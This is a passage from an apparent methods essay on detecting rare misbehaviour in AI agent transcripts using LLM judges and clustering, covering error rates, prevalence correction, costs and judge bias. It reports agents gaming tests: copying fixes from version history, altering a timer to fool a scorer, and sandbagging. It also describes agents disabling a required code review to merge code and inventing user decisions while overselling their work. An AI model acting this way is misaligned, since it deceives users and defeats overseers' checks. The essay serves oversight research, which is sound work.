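The searches failed mostly because people wrote about the same thing in different words. For a request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names, but Blair and Maron found further documents that called it an "event", a "problem" or a "difficulty". People who might have been to blame were especially likely to use a euphemism such as "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with someone remarking, without naming the accident, that everybody knew why they were there.

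Another request concerned a device that turned out to have at least five names, including "wire warp" and "Roman circle method". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours following these names from one document to the next, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

A language model that reads every document would recognise many of these as references to the accident, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to model judges. The lawyers' mistaken confidence matters more here. They knew the case well, and when Blair and Maron showed them the same documents again, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. But they saw only the documents their searches returned. On average 79% of those were relevant, so the results looked good and gave no sign of what was missing.

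Blair quotes Gerard Salton, a pioneer of text retrieval, as arguing that this level of recall was typical of working systems and even a high standard. IBM claimed that its own studies had found recall of 80 to 90%. Few people could settle the matter, because measuring recall on a collection of this size had taken Blair and Maron six months, with six support staff, and cost almost half a million dollars.

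## How often are the results right?

Most of the documents the BART lawyers' searches returned were relevant. An evaluator who searches for rare misbehaviour should expect a far lower share of relevant results, even if the judge seldom makes mistakes.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the history copies in the invented corpus and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. It finds 45 of the 50 true cases. But 2% of the other 9,950 transcripts is 199, so its precision is

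$$\frac{45}{45 + 199} \approx 0.18.$$

More than four out of five flags are false. Honest transcripts outnumber true cases by about 200 to 1, so the judge has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to find a copy.

The same judge would be much more precise if the behaviour were common. Cursor found history copying in 9% of one model's runs. At that rate, the corpus would contain 900 copies, and the judge would flag 810 of them along with 182 honest transcripts, so its precision would be 82%. On a test set of 50 copies and 50 honest transcripts, it would flag 45 copies and, on average, one honest transcript, which is a precision of 98%. Precision measured on that test set would therefore greatly overstate the judge's precision in a corpus where copying is rare.

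A second model could check the 244 flagged transcripts. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and removes 90% of the false ones, an average of 40.5 true and 19.9 false cases remain. Precision rises to 67%, and recall falls to 81%. The second check may do worse in practice, because the 199 false cases are honest transcripts that the first model misclassified as cheating, and the second model may make the same mistakes.

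### How accurate are real judges?

METR built MALT partly because it had no reliable labels for testing its own judges. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If an evaluator used the unreviewed transcripts as harmless examples, even a perfect judge would seem to raise false alarms on about 6% of them. METR reports results only for the reviewed transcripts.

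The judges scored each transcript from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best judges caught 87% of cheating runs, close to the 86% that Zhong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini on ImpossibleBench. They caught 78% of sandbagging runs, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable in a small evaluation, but in the invented corpus it would produce about 500 false flags. At 87% recall, 8% of all flags would be correct.

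METR's test was also easier than ordinary use in some ways. It compared runs that showed the behaviour with entirely harmless ones, and left out runs with other oddities, such as an agent guessing answers by brute force. The dataset has only 103 unprompted examples of cheating, so the 87% could easily be several points off. For sandbagging, METR mostly had to instruct Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, and the underperformance was often obvious.

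The judges still missed some obvious cases. In one, the agent had to make code run faster. It altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure only a thousandth of the time that had passed. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR also found that judges rarely used the scores between 0 and 10. Few transcripts therefore lie near any threshold, which makes it hard to trade a little recall for fewer false alarms.

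Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on narrower questions. Each question was whether an agent's work met one specific requirement, and human annotators had already decided the answer. The test included 843 questions about coding transcripts, which averaged 49,400 tokens, about as long as those in the invented corpus.

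GPT-5.4 did best on these, with a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, close to the 90.5% that human annotators scored against the final labels. But this is too low for finding rare behaviour. A judge with that balanced accuracy could miss 10.6% of true cases and wrongly flag 10.6% of honest transcripts. In the invented corpus, it would flag about 1,055 honest transcripts and 45 true cases, so only 4% of the flagged transcripts would be true cases.

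Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found that the judge models often accepted partial evidence. In a simplified example based on a real transcript, an agent was supposed to keep its hidden instructions private. It refused to reveal a secret key but named the hidden rule behind its refusal. The judge passed the agent for protecting the key, although the question was about the instructions.

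Judges also made mistakes by adding demands that weren't in the rubric. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. An evaluator could therefore get quite different rates of misbehaviour from judges with similar overall scores.

These three models shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding transcripts, so a second check by a different model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. Deshpande and colleagues found much more agreement among their best judges, though even those judges scored low. The type of question may explain the difference. Checking one explicit requirement leaves less room for interpretation than recognising subtle cheating, which Deshpande and colleagues' judges tended to excuse.

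Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether a judge can handle several questions in one prompt, which Dubois and colleagues had left open. With four or five requirements per prompt, every model they tested did worse on coding transcripts, often by ten percentage points or more. An evaluator who combines questions to avoid rereading the corpus may lose a lot of accuracy.

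### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate prevalence without finding out which flags are true. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $s$ the judge's recall and $f$ the share of honest transcripts that it wrongly flags. The share of all transcripts that it flags, $p$, is then

$$p = s\pi + f(1 - \pi),$$

and solving for the prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

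Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models. In the invented corpus, the judge flags 244 of 10,000 transcripts, or 2.44%. With a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimate is

$$\pi = \frac{0.0244 - 0.02}{0.9 - 0.02} = 0.005,$$

which is the true rate of 0.5%.

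But the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from labelled transcripts, and when the behaviour is rare, small errors in those estimates can greatly change the result. Suppose people label 300 honest transcripts. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the judge would flag about six of them on average. If it flags five, the estimated number of history copies in the corpus rises from 50 to 88. If it flags seven, the estimate falls to 12, and if it flags eight, the estimate is negative.

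*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. This happens when the judge is weak, meaning that it flags honest transcripts almost as often as dishonest ones.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the method carefully. It uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. In a test on 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of papers and slightly different error rates. They took the middle 95% of the results as a range that allows for uncertainty in both the selection of papers and the error rates.

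For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people check the judge's flags and then divide the confirmed count by its recall. False alarms then don't affect the estimate, but the evaluator still has to know the recall.

A low recall can make the count almost meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges that monitored agents handling transactions and found a recall of about 20% for known patterns of error. If such a judge reports problems in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured recall for patterns of error rather than for individual replies. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, so correcting the rate by dividing it by recall still gives zero.

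Agreement between AI judges doesn't guarantee that their results are right. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), the main judge classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents as misaligned. Judges from two other model families gave similar results, but all three found less misconduct than human annotators did.

The correction also assumes that the error rates measured on labelled transcripts hold for the rest of the corpus. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates can change with the transcripts the judge reads, so an evaluator can't safely reuse one agent's rates for another. For example, a judge tested on short runs may miss more in long ones. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of the new transcripts, but it has not yet tested its procedure with real judges.

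### Transluce's count of misbehaving coding agents

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce had a judge read about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and some from its own staff. The team had first read individual sessions and chosen two behaviours to count. One was overselling, where the agent leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The other was monitor evasion, where the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission.

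They classed a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of monitor evasion, a project required an approving review before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent switched off that requirement, added its code and switched the requirement back on. In a severe case of overselling, a faulty tool returned sixteen blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up sixteen decisions and saved them as the user's own.

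The team built each rubric in three steps:

1. They gave Claude Fable a rough description of the behaviour, some transcripts that showed it, and finished rubrics for other behaviours. Fable drafted a definition, a procedure and worked examples, which people reviewed and rewrote where necessary.
2. They applied the rubric to 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases that the judge called severe, and revised the wording. They also compared the judge's answers with a small set of transcripts that they had labelled by hand.
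3. After several rounds of revision, they had GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every severe case. It wrote the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and then decided whether to overturn the judge. People reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again.

The final judge was Claude Opus 5. It found the following rates:

| Sessions | Monitor evasion, severe | Monitor evasion, all | Overselling, severe | Overselling, all |
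|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% | 14.7% | 1.8% | 34.7% |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Transluce's conclusion gives severe rates of 1.9% and 1.8% for the whole collection, but these apply only to SWE-chat. With both sources combined, each rate is about 1.1%.

One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half the total. Without those cases, the SWE-chat rate would also be about 1.1%. The team suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate would have been higher if the team had counted only sessions where evasion was possible.

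The team doesn't report how many transcripts they labelled by hand or how often the judge's labels matched theirs, so readers can't correct the rates for the judge's errors. Those corrections could be large. If the judge caught 90% of the cases of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate would be about 1.0%. If it missed half of the cases but raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 3.8%.

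Transluce's own sessions provide some evidence against frequent false alarms. The judge found almost no severe cases in more than 3,600 of these sessions, so it can't have wrongly called many of them severe. It could still make that mistake more often in SWE-chat, where the users and projects are different.

Missed cases are a bigger concern than false alarms. The checks on severe cases tested only for false alarms, and the rubric required strong evidence in the transcript before the judge could call a case severe. At a rate of 2%, the 100 random sessions in the second step would have contained only about two severe cases to learn from. The team also found omissions hard to catch, because the judge had to check the entire transcript to notice, for instance, that an agent had never started a required review.

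The much higher rates for all cases depend more on how borderline cases are judged. In one example, an agent had added a link to a website's menu but couldn't see the page without logging in. It had good reason to think the link was there, but it listed the link under "Verified working". Under the rubric, this is overselling but not severe, and according to the notes on the example, repeated judgements could differ.

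The team warns that the data can't support a ranking of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 oversold its work in 62.2% of 37 sessions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 17.4% of 46, but these samples are small, and users gave the models different tasks.

### What makes a cluster right?

A cluster contains no verdict on any single transcript, so its precision is harder to define. Suppose software produces a cluster named "Copies the fix from the version history". An evaluator has to check whether the members belong together, whether the name describes them, and whether the pattern is a problem. The cluster might mix copying with innocent lookups of older code. Its members might all be innocent lookups under a misleading name. Or the name and the members might both be right, but the task allowed agents to consult later versions of the code.

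Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 conversations in 183 Clio clusters by hand. Some clusters came from ordinary use and others from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The cluster names were accurate for 99% of the ordinary clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. The inaccurate names for flagged clusters usually described the harm too vaguely.

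They also compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This matters for agent transcripts because they are much longer than most chats.

None of these checks shows whether a pattern is harmful. Tamkin and colleagues treat clusters as leads to investigate further, and Anthropic doesn't automatically punish accounts based on a cluster alone. With Hodoscope, too, the reviewer decides whether a pattern is harmful.

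### Clio's 94%

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, such as financial planning and theology, in 15 languages. Clio summarised the conversations and grouped them into small clusters without being given the list of topics. Claude then received the list and assigned each cluster to one topic. This placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

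On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics, the figure was 84%. Some of those topics overlapped, and Claude's reluctance to write about them may have lowered the quality of the test conversations.

Supplying the topic list made the task easier. When Clio generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst interested in geopolitics might never look.

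The 94% is also weak evidence of how well Clio would find misbehaviour. The test measured whether Clio could recover what users had asked about, but misbehaviour depends on what the assistant did. Clio could score 100% on this kind of test and still scatter the 50 history copies among clusters for different bugs.

Each topic in the test also had almost 1,000 conversations, so none was rare. A more relevant test would mix a few dozen examples of a known misbehaviour into thousands of transcripts of the same tasks done honestly, and check whether the examples formed a cluster that a reviewer would notice.

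### Clusters that captured broken tools

Shaked and Nagisetty (2026), in *OmicsBench*, clustered what agents did rather than the topics they worked on. They sampled 150 subtasks from their benchmark of long data-analysis tasks in biology and collected every attempt that scored below 0.7 out of 1. Claude Opus 5 compared each answer with the correct one and described how the agent had gone wrong, without mentioning particular genes, diseases or files. This kept failures from grouping by biological subject. They then clustered the descriptions with HDBSCAN, which can leave unusual attempts out of any cluster.

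The software grouped 54% of the failed attempts into 15 clusters. The researchers discarded three of the clusters. Two of these, with 221 and 158 attempts, contained failures caused by tool outages, so the attempts belonged together but the agents weren't at fault. The third contained 137 attempts with nothing in common. Some agents had run out of time without writing an answer, while others had used gene positions from the wrong version of a genome.

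These three clusters held more than a fifth of the clustered attempts. Someone who counted all 15 clusters as ways agents fail would have blamed the agents for hundreds of failures caused by broken tools. The researchers avoided this mistake by examining the clusters, and also edited every name and definition by hand.

The other 12 clusters covered 42% of the failed attempts. Some were quite specific, such as writing an answer from memory without opening the data. Answering from memory accounted for half of Grok 4.3's clustered attempts, compared with at most 7% for any other combination of model and agent software.

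Shaked and Nagisetty also had Opus 5 label the same failed attempts with 13 types of failure chosen in advance. Both methods pointed to agents choosing the wrong set of results to submit, often by including far too many. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Opus 5 interpreted the attempts for both methods, so any misreading could affect both.

To test the labels, the researchers had Opus 5 label another 100 failed attempts twice. The two rounds agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers didn't compare the labels with human judgements, and Opus 5 could mislabel a type of failure the same way in both rounds.

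## What does each strategy cost?

Both strategies cost money for computing, because a language model must read the corpus, and both take people's time, because somebody must check the results. The computing bill is easier to predict than the checking time. In a search, the judge rereads the transcripts for every new question, while in clustering a model reads them once to write summaries, and the software works from those.

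### The price of one reading

Model providers charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). A search with $Q$ questions and $N$ transcripts costs

$$C_{\text{search}} = Q N \left[(L + r)\,p_{\text{in}} + a\,p_{\text{out}}\right],$$

where $L$ is the average length of a transcript, $r$ the length of the rubric and $a$ the length of the judge's answer, all in tokens. The two prices, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, are per token. Clustering whole transcripts costs

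$$C_{\text{cluster}} = N \left[(L + i)\,p_{\text{in}} + s\,p_{\text{out}}\right] + N s\,p_{\text{emb}} + C_{\text{names}},$$

where $i$ is the length of the summarising instructions, $s$ the length of a summary, $p_{\text{emb}}$ the price of embedding a token, and $C_{\text{names}}$ the cost of naming the clusters.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI lists the same prices as Haiku's for its small model, GPT-6 Luna. Embedding costs very little because the software embeds only the summaries. *OpenAI API Pricing*, a third-party price list, lists OpenAI's larger embedding model at $0.13 per million tokens.

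The table applies these prices to the invented corpus. It assumes 1,000-token rubrics, 300-token answers, and 100-token summaries. In both columns, Opus 5.5 names the 100 clusters for about $4.

| | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, one question | $2,100 | $53 |
| Search, twenty questions asked separately | $42,000 | $1,050 |
| Clustering whole transcripts | $2,040 | $55 |
| Clustering single actions | $3,900 | $103 |

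Asking one question of every transcript costs about as much as one clustering run, since either way a model reads 500 million tokens once. Asking twenty questions costs twenty times as much but gives the evaluator twenty verdicts on each transcript, whereas the clustering run only groups the transcripts by one facet.

Some details can change these figures considerably. If an Opus judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, one question would cost $400 more. Anthropic also charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts had 150,000 tokens each, and the others were short enough to keep the total the same, reading all of them would cost $110 instead of $50. Anthropic gives a 50% discount on jobs that don't need an immediate answer, which halves the model costs of both strategies.

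### Cheaper ways to ask twenty questions

An evaluator with twenty questions can put several rubrics into one prompt. They can also use prompt caching. The provider stores the processed transcript for a few minutes and charges much less to reuse it. With Opus 5.5, storing a transcript costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs a twentieth of that price.

| Twenty questions | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
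|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | $42,000 | $1,050 |
| Five per prompt | $10,000 | $250 |
| One per prompt, with caching | $6,400 | $208 |
| All twenty in one prompt | $4,000 | $100 |

Putting all the questions in a single prompt is cheapest, but Peng and colleagues found that judges' accuracy often fell by ten percentage points or more with only four or five requirements per prompt. Caching avoids that loss because the judge still answers one question at a time, and it costs less than putting five questions in each prompt.

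Caching helps only if the evaluator has all twenty questions ready at the start, and people looking for unexpected behaviour rarely do. Someone who searches for history copying, reads the results and decides the next day to search for GitHub downloads has to pay for another full reading. Rewording a rubric also means paying for another full reading. According to Transluce, even changing the metadata the model sees in Docent, for example by adding the agent's score, makes the saved results unusable. Testing each draft rubric on 100 transcripts before the full reading costs only about $21 with Opus 5.5.

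Filtering the transcripts first reduces the cost proportionally. If a database query selects 1,500 of the 10,000 transcripts, one question costs $315 with Opus 5.5. But the filter may exclude relevant cases. For example, selecting only transcripts that contain `git log` would miss agents that downloaded the fix from GitHub.

Sampling has no such bias, and Transluce recommends it for large collections. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would cost $210 to search and would almost certainly include at least one of the 50 history copies. On average it would include about five, which is enough to discover the behaviour but not to measure it precisely, since the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Sampling is riskier for clustering, because five lookups among 50,000 actions are harder to notice as a group than 50 among 500,000.

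### Changing the facet

Clustering also becomes more expensive when the evaluator decides to group the transcripts differently. Suppose they group them by the task requested, get clusters of date-formatting bugs and database errors, and then decide to group by how the agent solved the task instead. The old summaries don't contain that information, so a model has to read the whole corpus again, which costs about $2,000 with Opus 5.5 or $50 with Haiku 5.5.

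Extracting both facets during the first reading would have added little more than $20 to the Opus bill, since the model would have written only 100 more tokens per transcript. So it makes sense to extract several facets at once, as Clio does, even if some turn out to be useless. Changing the number of clusters is also cheap, because the summaries and embeddings can be reused and only the cluster names need redoing.

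### Why single actions cost more

At 50 actions per transcript, the invented corpus has 500,000 actions of about 1,000 tokens each. A model that summarises them one by one reads the same transcripts as before, but it reads the instructions 500,000 times instead of 10,000. Hodoscope's instructions, which include worked examples, are roughly 800 tokens long, so they nearly double the input. The output also grows, from 100 tokens for a summary of a whole transcript to 1,500 for summaries of its 50 actions at 30 tokens each.

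Zhong and colleagues paid about $35, mostly for the summaries, to process the 11,855 actions in their comparison of iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models, or about 0.3 cents per action. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio would cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about 0.05 cents each. Part of the difference comes from the models, since Hodoscope used GPT-5.2 and Clio used the much cheaper Claude 3 Haiku. Hodoscope's texts were also longer. An action and its result averaged about 11,000 characters, or roughly 2,700 tokens, while Tamkin and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation.

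Clio's estimate, at 2024 prices, is $45.00 for extracting a facet, $3.75 for naming 1,000 clusters and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. The naming figure looks too low because it assumes 1,000 input tokens per cluster, enough for ten summaries, but Clio gives the naming model 100 summaries. With all 100, naming would cost about $31 and the whole run about $76. That is still very cheap, but this is for short chats, and agent transcripts can easily be 50 times as long.

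### Can cheaper models do the work?

Zhong and colleagues also ran their ranking test with GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large in place of the default models, without adjusting the prompt, and Hodoscope worked about as well. Both replacements date from 2024 and are older than the agents whose actions they processed. At GPT-4o-mini's listed price of $0.15 per million input tokens, the $35 run would have cost about $7.

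The test covered only three collections, and the default version also found the patterns in all of them quickly. Still, the result is plausible, because describing a command in two short lines is easy and the reviewer makes the harder judgement. GPT-4o-mini did far worse as a judge, catching none of the cheating runs on ImpossibleBench at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Using a cheaper summarising model is therefore less risky than using a cheaper judge. The fairer comparison in the table of costs for the invented corpus may be between clustering with Haiku 5.5 and searching with Opus 5.5.

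### Embeddings with readable labels

Ordinary embeddings take little compute to reuse, but nobody can tell what any one of their numbers means. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built embeddings in which each number has a label. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the text, and a sparse autoencoder records which of about 65,000 features are active. The autoencoder is a network trained to break the model's internal activity into separate features. One feature might respond to mentions of dogs, another to a model repeating itself in a loop. A single reading checks for tens of thousands of properties without the investigator having to name any of them.

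To compare two collections, the researchers counted how often each feature occurred in each and had a language model describe the largest differences. They also tried using only a language model, which read answers to the same prompt and listed how they differed. By their count, the second method used two to eight times as many tokens.

The sparse autoencoder method saved the most tokens when Jiang and colleagues compared each of three models with nine others. It used 3.5 million tokens, while the two versions of the language-model method used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The sparse autoencoder method could reuse its embeddings for every comparison, whereas the language model had to process the answers again each time. When only two models were compared, the language-model method used about twice as many tokens as the sparse autoencoder method. The ratios in dollars may differ, because the methods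 used models with different prices.

The cheaper method also found larger differences on average. For example, it found that Grok-4 asked users to clarify ambiguous requests more often than the other models did. In comparisons of two collections, though, the method's findings applied to about as many of the distinctive responses as the language model's findings did, or slightly fewer.

The autoencoder method isn't ready for agent transcripts, because the software accepted only texts of up to 2,048 tokens, about a twenty-fifth of an average transcript in the invented corpus. Goodfire, the company that supplied the autoencoder, had also removed many features related to harm, which may be the ones an evaluator needs.

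### Reviewers' time

If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each flag by reading the cited passage and the messages around it, the 244 flags for history copying in the earlier example would take about 20 hours, with almost 17 of those hours spent on false alarms. Twenty questions with similar results would take about 400 hours.

A cheap judge can therefore cost more overall. If Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts and Opus 5.5 only 2%, Haiku would save $2,047 in computing but add about 25 hours of human review. It would save money overall only if reviewers cost less than about $82 an hour. A compromise is to have Haiku read every transcript and Opus check the ones it flags, at about 21 cents per flagged transcript.

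Measuring recall takes far more time than checking flags. Reading the 300 unflagged transcripts from the earlier example in full takes 750 hours, and using a cheaper judge doesn't reduce that time.

Reviewing clusters can be much quicker. Zhong and colleagues report that they made each of their discoveries in less than ten minutes, looking at no more than 12 actions. In their ranking tests, the text a reviewer had to read to reach the first case was less than 5% as long as an average transcript.

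Those times come from the tool's developers, and two of the three exploits were already public. The times exclude the work of confirming a discovery and any time spent on maps that show nothing wrong. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 15 models in the Commit0 comparison would need two and a half hours. That is far less than 20 hours, but the reviewer would have only a few examples, while the person checking flags would have 45 confirmed cases.

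### What falling prices change

Prices for small models have risen and then fallen. Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens when Tamkin and colleagues made their estimate. By October 2025, Anthropic was charging $1 for Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 now costs $0.10. The summaries that accounted for $45 of Clio's estimate would have cost $180 with Haiku 4.5 and would cost $18 with Haiku 5.5. With a strong model, one question about the invented corpus would cost about $7,900 at the price of Claude Opus 4.1 and $2,100 at the price of Opus 5.5.

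Now that models can read transcripts cheaply, there is less financial reason to use clustering or embedding retrieval. With Haiku 5.5, clustering whole transcripts saves only about $1,000 compared with asking twenty separate questions. Embedding the full text of the corpus with OpenAI's larger embedding model would cost about $65, slightly more than having Haiku 5.5 read it. Computing costs are now a minor reason to avoid a search if an evaluator already knows what to look for and has a cheap judge that is accurate enough.

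More accurate judges would shorten the 20 hours of checking that follow each question, but lower prices would not. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, the judge would flag about 65 transcripts instead of 244, and a reviewer could check them in five and a half hours.

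## How do the investigator's expectations shape the result?

Cheap models let an evaluator ask more questions, but somebody still has to think of the questions and write them. People who cluster transcripts make similar decisions when they choose what the software compares and which groups to examine.

### What a question takes for granted

An evaluator who asks "Which models cheat?" will get a list of models and may never notice that the tasks are at fault, as some CVE-Bench tasks seemed to be.

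Questions that compare two things are especially risky. Transluce warns Docent's users that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if no valid one exists. It advises against asking, for example, whether one model spends less time than another exploring files before it starts writing code. Users should instead have a model assess the time spent exploring in each transcript, then draw their own conclusion from the resulting chart. Transluce recommends direct comparisons only for proposing hypotheses.

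Some of the problem remains in its own sample prompts. One is a request for the main reasons why GPT-5.1 Codex underperforms GPT-5 Codex, with instructions for the coding agent to find tasks where the newer model does worse on average and compare a failed run with the older model's successful ones.

Suppose two identical agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task and make three attempts at each. By chance alone, the first agent will have the lower average on about 34% of the tasks. With 100 tasks, the model would have about 34 "regressions" to explain, each with a real failure and a real success to compare. It could describe each one accurately and still wrongly conclude that the agents differ.

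A question can also suggest its own answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested language models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. The models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question named a wrong option instead of the right one. The benchmark didn't involve judging transcripts, but "Did the agent copy the fix from the version history?" also names an answer, unlike "How did the agent arrive at its fix?"

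### How much can a hint change a verdict?

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested hints on judges that could check the facts. Each judge had the agent's transcript and tools for inspecting the finished work, such as running code or querying a database. It assessed each item three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

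Each of the four judges assessed about 980 items from five datasets. The false expert opinion overturned 38% of the verdicts that Claude Opus 4.7 got right without it. The figure was 28% for GPT-OSS-120B, 24% for Qwen3-235B and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 had been the most accurate of the four without the false opinion.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and failed the run. The researchers had other models classify such reversals. The judge had reached the right conclusion before overriding it in 75% of Opus 4.7's reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. Asking for evidence therefore helps only slightly. When Sonnet 4.6 had to cite evidence for each requirement, the share of correct verdicts overturned fell from 18% to 16%.

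This was a severe test, because the hint always contradicted the judge's own verdict. A much weaker hint began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the agent might not have finished. It still overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the confident version.

Brown and colleagues also varied the wording. They gave Sonnet 4.6 transcripts of failed runs and a list of seven or nine failure types, and asked it to mark the types it saw. They then added a note, supposedly from an expert, that mentioned every type on the list. For example, if Sonnet marked two of seven types without the note and four with it, it had added two of the five it had left unmarked, or 40%.

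| What the note did | Share of remaining failure types the judge added |
|---|---|
| Stated that the transcript showed these failures | 65% |
| Told the judge to treat the transcript as showing them | 46% |
| Told the judge to check for them | 24% |
| Reported that an expert had flagged them for checking | 22% |

Attributing the claim to a domain expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to another language model (80% and 38%). In a separate comparison, the word "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly" (62% and 22%).

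The lower two rows are closest to an ordinary search, because a rubric is a request to check. Even there, the judge added more than a fifth of the remaining types. The researchers had no correct answers for this part of the experiment, so some of these may have been real failures that the judge had overlooked.

The hint also overturned a larger share of the judges' correct passes than of their correct fails on four of the five datasets, all except SWE-bench Verified. On one set of database tasks, it overturned 61% of correct passes and 34% of correct fails. An investigator who suspects misconduct is therefore likely to push the judge toward failing the work, the direction in which its verdicts are easier to change.

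### Scores and earlier verdicts

An earlier score can act as a hint too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score that the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

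In another test, on a company's human-labelled data, showing the judge a false earlier label changed 10% of its correct answers to that label. Evaluators who use a second model to check the first model's flags should therefore hide the first model's verdicts from the second.

Judges can still see some metadata, such as the test results that CAISI gave its judges. Accurate test results help a judge understand the run, whereas seeing another judge's opinion could bias it towards agreeing.

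### Do two wordings with the same meaning give the same answer?

Even without any hint, a judge's answers depend on how the prompt is phrased. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials for each prompt and judge, and found that the majority verdict changed for several questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways. Restructuring its clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

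For rare behaviour, a much smaller shift would matter. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of the history copies in the invented corpus and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. Suppose the evaluator measures those error rates, then rewords the rubric slightly, and the false-alarm rate rises to 3% without anyone noticing. The judge now flags 3.4% of the corpus. The evaluator corrects for the old error rates and gets

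$$\frac{0.0344 - 0.02}{0.9 - 0.02} \approx 0.016.$$

That is about 160 copies, when the corpus contains 50.

### When to stop refining a rubric

Examples in a rubric can steer a judge as well. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt, their strongest judge caught fewer cheating runs.

The person who refines a rubric also decides when it is finished. They read some flagged transcripts, revise the wording and run the judge again until the results look right. Someone who expects cheating in 1% of runs will probably look for mistakes in the rubric if the judge flags 6%, and accept the rubric if it flags 1%. The lawyers in the BART case also stopped searching when they were satisfied, but they had found at most a fifth of the relevant documents.

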